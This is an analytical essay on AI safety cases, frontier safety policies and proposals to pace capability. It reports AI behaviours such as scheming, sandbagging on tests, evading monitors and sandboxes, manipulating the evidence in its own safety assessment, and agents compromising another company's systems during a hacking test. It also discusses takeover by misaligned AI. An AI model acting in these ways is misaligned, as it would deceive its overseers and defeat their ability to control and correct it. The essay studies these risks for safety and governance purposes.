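| No leading system is a reasoning model | 17% | 59% | Manifold, February 2026 |
| At least one leading reasoning model uses neuralese | 38% | 87% | Manifold, December 2025 |
| All leading reasoning models use neuralese | 34% | 69% | Manifold, December 2025 |
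| Linguistic drift in a leading model | 48% | 79% | Manifold, October 2025 |
| Steganography in a leading model | 35% | 52% | Manifold, May 2026 |
| Alien reasoning in a leading model | 24% | 34% | Manifold, May 2026 |

These prices are weak evidence. The market on whether at least one model will use neuralese had about seven traders, and the others seem to have had two each. Traders put the chance that all leading reasoning models will use neuralese by January 2027 only four points below the chance that any will, even though every leading company would have to change its design for all of them to use it. A separate Manifold market, *SOTA AI at EOY 2026 a reasoning model?*, stood at 94 percent in December 2025. That implies a 6 percent chance that it won't be, almost the same event that the table lists as 17 percent. The prices are also at least seven months old, which is a long time in this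 field.

### An outside review of DeepMind's inability case

Google DeepMind has published one of the few detailed inability arguments for a real model. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need two abilities to cause such harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic awareness of its own situation. The company then used tests on proxy tasks to argue that the model lacked both, although lacking either one would be enough for the argument to hold.

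*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examined this argument with a method from safety engineering. The six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about a day a week for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They praised the company for publishing the case and its tests, structuring the case clearly, and being unusually open about what might defeat the argument. They accepted the test results as moderate evidence that the model was not highly stealthy on DeepMind's own tasks, but considered them weak evidence about the model in actual use.

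Many of the gaps they found were basic. DeepMind had not defined severe harm or said whether the case covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory. It applied the case to "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It had not ruled out that the model underperformed on purpose. It also gave no indication of when the case would expire, even though developers are working to increase situational awareness because it makes products more useful.

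Barrett and colleagues also dispute the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in under an hour. In each case, one change that passed ordinary checks caused the damage, and nobody had to hide anything. The Knight loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to get a harmful change past people who might be looking for one. But the model would have to succeed only once, and DeepMind offered little evidence that this takes the stealth of the most skilled humans.

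Their most important point for the order of tools concerns "precursor pathways", through which a model now in use could weaken the safeguards that its successor will face. A misaligned model might do this deliberately, but it could also happen because staff rely too much on AI and gradually stop checking its work. An inability argument can be correct for as long as the current model is in use and still fail to cover this damage. Suppose a model that cannot scheme writes a flawed monitor, and nobody notices. The flaw does no harm until a more capable model runs under that monitor. Developers therefore need a way to check AI-written safety work before they let models do much of it, which may be well before any model is dangerous itself.

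One round of the outside review took about four person-months, whereas Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview took a day. The outside reviewers acknowledge that developers under commercial pressure will want a quicker process than theirs.

### Whether safety cases start too late

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more generally that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but mostly use it for a finished model that someone wants to deploy. They point out that industries such as nuclear power and aerospace keep a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. An aircraft's safety comes from careful engineering decisions throughout its design, not just from testing.

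The engineers want AI safety cases to cover decisions that developers make much earlier. For example, a developer might change the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons. Managers might weigh the risks of a design whose reasoning is harder to read before anyone builds it. Feakins and colleagues also reject a suggestion in the AI literature that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak systems. They think a safe organisation matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

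Clymer and colleagues have a partial reply, since they count internal use, such as automating AI research, as deployment. Their cases would therefore start well before public release. They also write that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about whether to continue training, and they want auditors to keep checking a case after deployment and withdraw approval if the case no longer holds. They could add that aircraft engineers can predict a good deal from a design, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that many of the quantitative methods from other industries will carry over to AI.

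This reply works for the inability argument, which depends on what the finished model can do and not on how the developer made it. It works less well for trustworthiness, because how the developer trained the model may be some of the best evidence about what it will do when nobody is testing it. Clymer's view of the benefits also favours starting early. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* he expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking among researchers, which is more useful while they can still change the design.

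The objection is strongest against a case like Schulz's. The developer's choice of architecture and training rewards determines whether a model will reason in readable text. If the first safety case comes after training and the reasoning turns out to be unreadable, the developer has to retrain the model, find a translator it can trust, or give up the argument.

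## Company policies and laws that pair capabilities with safeguards

Someone has to decide what a system's safety case must show before people use the system. Developers make part of this decision in advance in their frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA. The policies are good evidence of which orderings developers publicly accept, but weaker evidence that an ordering is right or that a developer will keep to it when doing so is expensive.

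### If-then commitments and tripwires

These policies are built from "if-then commitments". *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, called a "tripwire", then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. Companies had already published tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them, so Karnofsky proposed five criteria. A tripwire should correspond to a plausible way of causing harm, the safeguards against that harm should be hard to build, and the damage without them should be very large. The tripwire should also be described exactly enough to guide the design of a test, and the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon.

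If-then commitments are meant for safeguards that are hard to build, because those need lead time. If a cheap, quick measure removes a risk, developers can adopt it as soon as the risk looks plausible, without committing years ahead. Karnofsky's examples of hard safeguards are models that users cannot "jailbreak" (trick into breaking their rules), weights that outsiders cannot steal even with an insider's help, and a sound plan against models that seek power their developers never meant them to have. He wrote that it wasn't clear how or when anyone could reliably achieve the last of these, so a developer that makes an if-then commitment about such models is promising to wait for a tool that nobody yet knows how to build.

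Karnofsky's criterion for damage was a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. He counted only losses that would remain after society reacted to the new capability. Large-scale fraud may fail this test, because banks would probably strengthen their defences after the first incidents.

Karnofsky also wanted a "limit eval" for each tripwire, the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within about a year. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Developers can then use cheaper tests of skills that the hard task requires, and a model that fails those is probably far from the tripwire. A model that passes the limit eval may still be harmless in practice, but developers would have no harder test to show this, so he thinks they should act as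 if the danger were real.

Karnofsky's six candidates were help for amateurs with chemical or biological weapons, help for state weapons programmes, much cheaper mass persuasion, help for state hackers, faster discovery of software flaws, and automated AI research. He offered these as a sketch that further analysis might overturn. The only two of these areas in which both Anthropic and OpenAI have since set thresholds are chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research.

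### Anthropic's four thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July pairs each of four thresholds with two lists of safeguards. The first list covers what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for the protections it already uses against misuse and theft. "SL4" is a security level, defined by the research organisation RAND, that should stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights.

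| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-novel chemical and biological weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections, including filters on dangerous content, controls on who is exempt from them, red-teaming and security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, through the product or through stolen weights |
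| **Novel chemical and biological weapons:** a model replaces the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use; identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument, but strong enough to cover well-resourced teams, which probably means security near SL4 |
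| **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings:** people rely heavily on a system that has wide access and enough autonomy and capacity for deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Describe the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in regular public Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
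| **Automated research:** models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Pursue unconventional security research; log all critical development work and have AI check the logs; assess alignment partly through interpretability; find jailbreaks better than outside bug hunters do; submit Risk Reports to outside review | A strong argument that no user, thief, insider or AI system will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which probably means security near SL4 |

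Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation for non-novel weapons and misaligned systems, but gives no guarantee. It doesn't predict this for novel weapons or automated research, where its plans fall furthest short of the recommendation on preventing theft of model weights. For novel weapons, it promises nothing stronger than ASL-3, and for automated research, it plans to explore ways to improve security. Anthropic has therefore accepted in writing that strong weight security should come before both capabilities, but it has not promised to hold either back until that security exists.

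Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither covers the case that worries it most, in which several developers are closely matched and at least one is careless.

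In the industry column, Anthropic calls for arguments where earlier versions of the policy listed controls. It decided that fixed lists for future levels were too rigid. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would like third parties to judge. For misaligned systems, it expects roughly the progression that Clymer and colleagues described. A simple case based on what the model cannot do may be enough at first, but later cases will need restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model lacks a tendency to deceive. By the time AI automates research, it may produce much of the evidence in its own safety assessment, so Anthropic wants assessors to consider whether the AI has manipulated that evidence.

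The automated-research threshold is the hardest to apply. It requires progress to double, so that one year brings as much as two normally would. If models usually become nine times more effective in a year through more compute and better algorithms, they would have to become about 81 times more effective. The pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and automation must plausibly account for much of the increase. Since July, a steady pace does not count, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI. Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February and admits it is difficult to define in practice.

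In November 2026 Anthropic decided it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which the company based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling. That is sensible for a tripwire, since benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has been done.

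But outsiders can't check the company's expectation. According to Zinner, the filing does not identify the future models or include the size or timing of the expected acceleration. Even the observed figures were hard to interpret. METR calculated from Anthropic's unredacted August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. It thought the company could plausibly have crossed the line by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

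### OpenAI's halt rule and DeepMind's early safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat.

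The safeguards OpenAI must have in place depend on the model's stage as well as its capability level. A model with a High capability needs strong security controls during development. If that capability is in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because the model might get past the sandboxes and monitors that contain it. Safeguards against misuse have to work before OpenAI releases a model with High biological or cyber capability. At the Critical level, safeguards have to work during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. In April 2025 the company had not yet specified those safeguards, so the rule in all three areas was to halt further development until it had.

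The self-improvement category also includes an explicit lead time. A model reaches High when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI wrote that by then it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. But the only safeguard it requires at High in this category is security controls.

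OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is a superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. The two companies use different baselines, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but OpenAI's threshold appears to come later and carry the stricter consequence. A company whose progress had tripled could have reached the point where Anthropic's plans apply but not the point where OpenAI would have to stop.

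OpenAI also watches for abilities that would undermine its other safeguards. One is "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently on a test than in real conditions. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a test that overcomes the problem or by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Until it has such a test, it can apply its other thresholds to a sandbagging model only by assuming the model may be more capable than its results suggest.

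OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule to its Astra model. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also stopped some training for two weeks after AI agents running a hacking test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

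OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), which confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on September 3. The company had strengthened and tested its safeguards before then, so it followed its rule for release.

The rule for development is harder to judge. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as still in progress on August 18. OpenAI could fairly argue that the halt was meant to last only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that the work it allowed to continue met the new controls. But on that reading OpenAI decides when its own halt ends, and it wrote the new controls when it already had the model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing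 frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels that could bring severe risk. Google DeepMind (2025) states that it applies safety and security mitigations before a model reaches one of these "critical capability levels", as part of ordinary development. This approach comes closest of the three companies' to having the tool before the capability, but it works only if the company's early-warning tests reveal that a level is near.

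In April 2026 DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to its Frontier Safety Framework. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these levels and a stricter security standard. But it calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

The companies also disagree about which capabilities need a threshold. OpenAI halted some work over Astra's hacking ability, while Anthropic's table has no threshold for hacking. Yet Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic removed its earlier references to cyber operations without giving a reason. They suggest that the company may now think cyberattacks are unlikely to be catastrophic.

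### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The current version of Anthropic's policy dates from February 24, 2026. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. The new version dropped that commitment and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the industry. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself. Karnofsky, who had described if-then commitments as including delay where necessary, led the rewrite.

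Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of the argument, since a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead. But both firms can sustain a safe pace in the model if racing is dangerous enough and neither can hide a faster system for long.

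Anthropic (2026) also reported that the old thresholds were hard to apply in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky's limit evals have the same problem, because the tests closest to the real danger are also the slowest.

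Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain results made a weak case for action. Governments moved slowly, and some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later levels looked impossible for a single company to implement. It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

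Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will not cause the same reaction. An actual pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to address the competition problem.

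They discount this worry because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the old promise had an exception. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The first version of the policy limited this to an extreme emergency, but Anthropic later broadened it. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, under which OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

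The old and new policies differ even with the exception. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not do the same. Now it starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, the new policy therefore favours going ahead, while the old one favoured waiting.

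The rewrite also removed a threshold that served as an early warning, the point at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the old policy required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy has only the much higher threshold of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. Adding one would be useful, because the remaining threshold has been hard to apply.

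Williams and Freund argue in the new policy's favour that an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it would break. The old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The new Risk Reports also cover some internal models, and Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had. But the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Some people also lost trust in it because they had understood the commitment to pause as binding. Williams and Freund add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

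The competition argument is strongest against a long halt in development, and developers have been willing to take smaller steps alone. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training for several weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, November 30, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A developer that pauses release gives up less than one that pauses development because it can still use its best models internally, but the pause therefore does little about the risks of internal use.

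### What the laws add

Governments have begun to turn voluntary publication into a legal duty. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all prompt developers to write and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The Code details obligations in the EU's AI Act. SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the Code provides for "Safety and Security Reports". Williams and Freund think both kinds of report are broadly similar in content to Anthropic's Risk Reports.

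These rules make it easier to see which safeguards come before which capabilities, but developers still write the frameworks and can keep their legal documents separate from the policies that contain their thresholds. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document for California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing its most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

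The compliance document also depends on legal thresholds for computing power, which the Preparedness Framework does not use. A developer can estimate how much computing power a model will take before training it, but often has to test the finished model to learn what it can do. These thresholds can therefore give earlier notice, but they are little help in deciding which safeguard the model will need.

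Anthropic's chief executive now wants the law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside companies. It would also limit the speed of AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors) and pace the most advanced work more generally. He still considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. If the proposed law bound every leading developer, Anthropic would lose its main reason for not committing to its own recommendations.

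## Proposals to hold capability at a limit until a safety milestone is met

A developer can rewrite its own frontier safety policy, and the policy doesn't bind its competitors. Some researchers and company leaders therefore want nobody to build systems beyond a certain capability until researchers have finished a stated piece of safety work. So far, the proposals specify the capability limit in much more detail than the safety work.

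### From checklists to a call for slower progress

Bowman's *The Checklist* is an early version of such an ordering. Its first period, "Preparation", lasts until developers have transformative AI, roughly AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely. Bowman expected most of the necessary work to fall in this period, though problems from later periods motivate much of it. But the checklist does not hold capability back if the safety work is late. Staying at the frontier is one of its tasks, because Bowman thought Anthropic's safety research depended on it.

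*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues, April 2025) proposes four measures for developers whose AI agents automate or greatly speed up AI research. These developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does that work. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. They should also tell their governments promptly about potentially catastrophic risks, and protect their critical software from theft by insiders and outsiders. The measures are tied to a capability, but it is hard to test whether a developer understands its own training and testing.

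By September 2026, leaders at two of the top companies wanted to slow capability development. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for an industry slowdown. Less than a week later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

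*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes one of Amodei's measures, under which a developer that trains a model that advances the frontier would wait before using it to build stronger AI. This would give safety researchers time before the riskiest internal use, but a wait of fixed length would end whether or not the safety work had succeeded.

On September 29, AI companies made a more general commitment in a White House accord on superintelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes the accord as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safer systems, in a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A promise to develop standards is weaker than a limit, but Altman thinks a limit like the one Pachocki proposed in November could help fulfil that promise.

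### A limit based on pretraining loss

Pachocki's limit uses a number that developers already track. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next "token", a word or piece of a word, across a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For a test text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

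Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this one process. He published OpenAI's losses on internal code that the company keeps out of training. The German site KIberblick lists several of them in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The probabilities below are the geometric means these losses imply if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

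| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful chain of thought |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| The range he expects to matter next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown abilities that change the field |

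Pachocki proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and then the next limit would apply. He prefers loss to tests of particular tasks because models soon saturate those tests, whereas loss has been a consistent measure for years.

He also thinks time is short. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss near 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single company chat thread. According to KIberblick, he thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

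*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. A monitoring tool that takes a year to build would be ready before loss reached 0.70 at the earlier rate, but not at the later one.

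There are reasons to be cautious about these calculations. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, except that it must be above zero because text is never fully predictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, but only 22 percent if it were 0.40. Equal reductions in loss may therefore correspond to very different gains in ability.

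### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

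But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress made in that time, including the arrival of reasoning models.

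The second drawback is that developers can easily make a model's perplexity worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be unclear even then, for instance if a company had a real reason to train for something other than predicting the next token.

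Kaplan's third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project agree that the limit is incomplete. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still favour the limit because companies could add restrictions on later training once a first standard exists. This answers the first drawback better than the third, because if companies moved their computing power into a more dangerous kind of training, the limit could do harm before anyone extended it.

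Besides loss, Kaplan would measure the capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring the fully trained model would close the largest gap in Pachocki's proposal. Measuring evasion is the most useful for deciding which safety tools must exist before which capabilities, because it compares a model directly with a safety tool. A limit could then apply once models begin to get past the monitors that developers actually use. It would still need protection against models that fail such tests on purpose.

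### Which milestone, and who decides

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. This is a sensible choice because the present method works only while models reason in readable text, but he doesn't specify what test the successor must pass. Someone would have to decide how much misbehaviour the successor must catch, in which models, and how much help those models should get in evading it. Without such a standard, a company that wanted to continue could declare almost any improvement sufficient.

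A single limit may also need several milestones, because loss does not predict which abilities will appear at a given value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's curve each ability would arrive. The next fall in loss might make a model better at hacking or at biology, and a new way to monitor its reasoning would not protect its weights from theft. The thresholds in company policies are harder to measure, but they connect each danger to its own safeguards.

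Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether companies have complied, and they support the limit provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Each company now measures loss on its own private data, so the numbers can't be compared, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's post raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside companies.

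Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the loss of OpenAI's models kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would fall by about 0.23 in that time, as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open mathematical problems.

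### Stopping where AI can take over the safety work

The AI Futures Project chose a different stopping point, based on what AI can contribute to safety. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A draft alignment roadmap that supplements the scenario covers a harder situation, called Plan C. In it, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months, and no government will give it much more time. The company's leaders will slow down for several months if necessary, so they mainly have to decide when to use those months.

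The roadmap uses three levels of capability. At the first, AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive. AI at this level is very useful for safety work, but also capable enough for deliberate deception to be a serious concern. The second level is the minimum for a "handoff", in which people let AI systems manage the rest of AI development. These systems could automate AI research and continuing technical safety work if developers first aligned them and improved some narrow skills. The third is the highest level at which people can still reliably control the systems at a reasonable cost.

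By default, the company should stop scaling general capability at the second level. Reaching that level does not justify a handoff, because a system can be capable of the work without being trustworthy. During the pause, the company tries to make its systems both aligned and good at the work they would take over, which includes building safe successors, handling threats from outside the company and making strategic decisions. It should hand over this work only when the systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make each generation of successors better in all these respects. This is a demanding form of Clymer and colleagues' deference argument, because people would be trusting the AI's judgement about the next system and every one after it.

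A company has reason not to stop earlier because its lead is limited, and any time it uses on an early pause is unavailable later. Suppose the lead allows a six-month pause. If AI makes safety research three times as fast at an early level and ten times as fast at the handoff level, the pause yields 18 months' worth of research at the early level and 60 months' worth at the handoff level. Waiting also lets researchers study the systems they may have to trust. This argument depends on the risk before the handoff level being fairly low compared with the risk after it. An earlier pause does better in Gan's model, largely because AI does not make safety research much more productive in that model.

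The roadmap allows for exceptions. A company with a long lead can pause earlier and still have enough time at the handoff level. If security is poor and rivals advance mainly by copying stolen models, going slowly from the start has little downside, because the rivals slow down too. If people might lose control of systems before the handoff level, stopping earlier is a natural choice, but under the roadmap a company would generally accept some of that risk to have more time later.

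Raising capability further before a handoff would usually help little, because people would have to check the stronger systems' work and could not keep up. A company might still continue if it had strong evidence that its systems would remain safe at the next capability level.

This plan depends on developers recognising the second level when they reach it, and they have already struggled to tell how much their models speed up research. Its writers, who call the draft very rough, expect that in practice companies will scale past the right stopping point and gradually lose control of the work, without ever deciding on a handoff. They also think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan, because the company would have so little time.

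### Rivals, secret projects and lost benefits

A common limit answers one objection to unilateral pauses, because companies that respect it cannot overtake one that stops. But it also creates a new temptation to break the agreement, since companies could keep discovering better training methods while they wait and then use them to advance very quickly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, counts this among the problems that Anthropic's reply raises. Larsen and colleagues call the unused progress an "overhang" and add that thieves could pass it to other developers. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms too. But they argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained now, and that lifting the limit gradually would reduce the danger.

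There is some evidence that a leading company will accept the disadvantages of stopping. The Rupture Brief reports that, in a November essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman described a September pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's top models, which put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The essay named no outside verifier, so other companies would have to trust OpenAI's own account of the pause.

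In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to go public. A company in that position might sincerely want a limit and still choose one that protects its lead. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers this objection, because lawmakers would set the rules, though the companies would still supply much of the technical advice.

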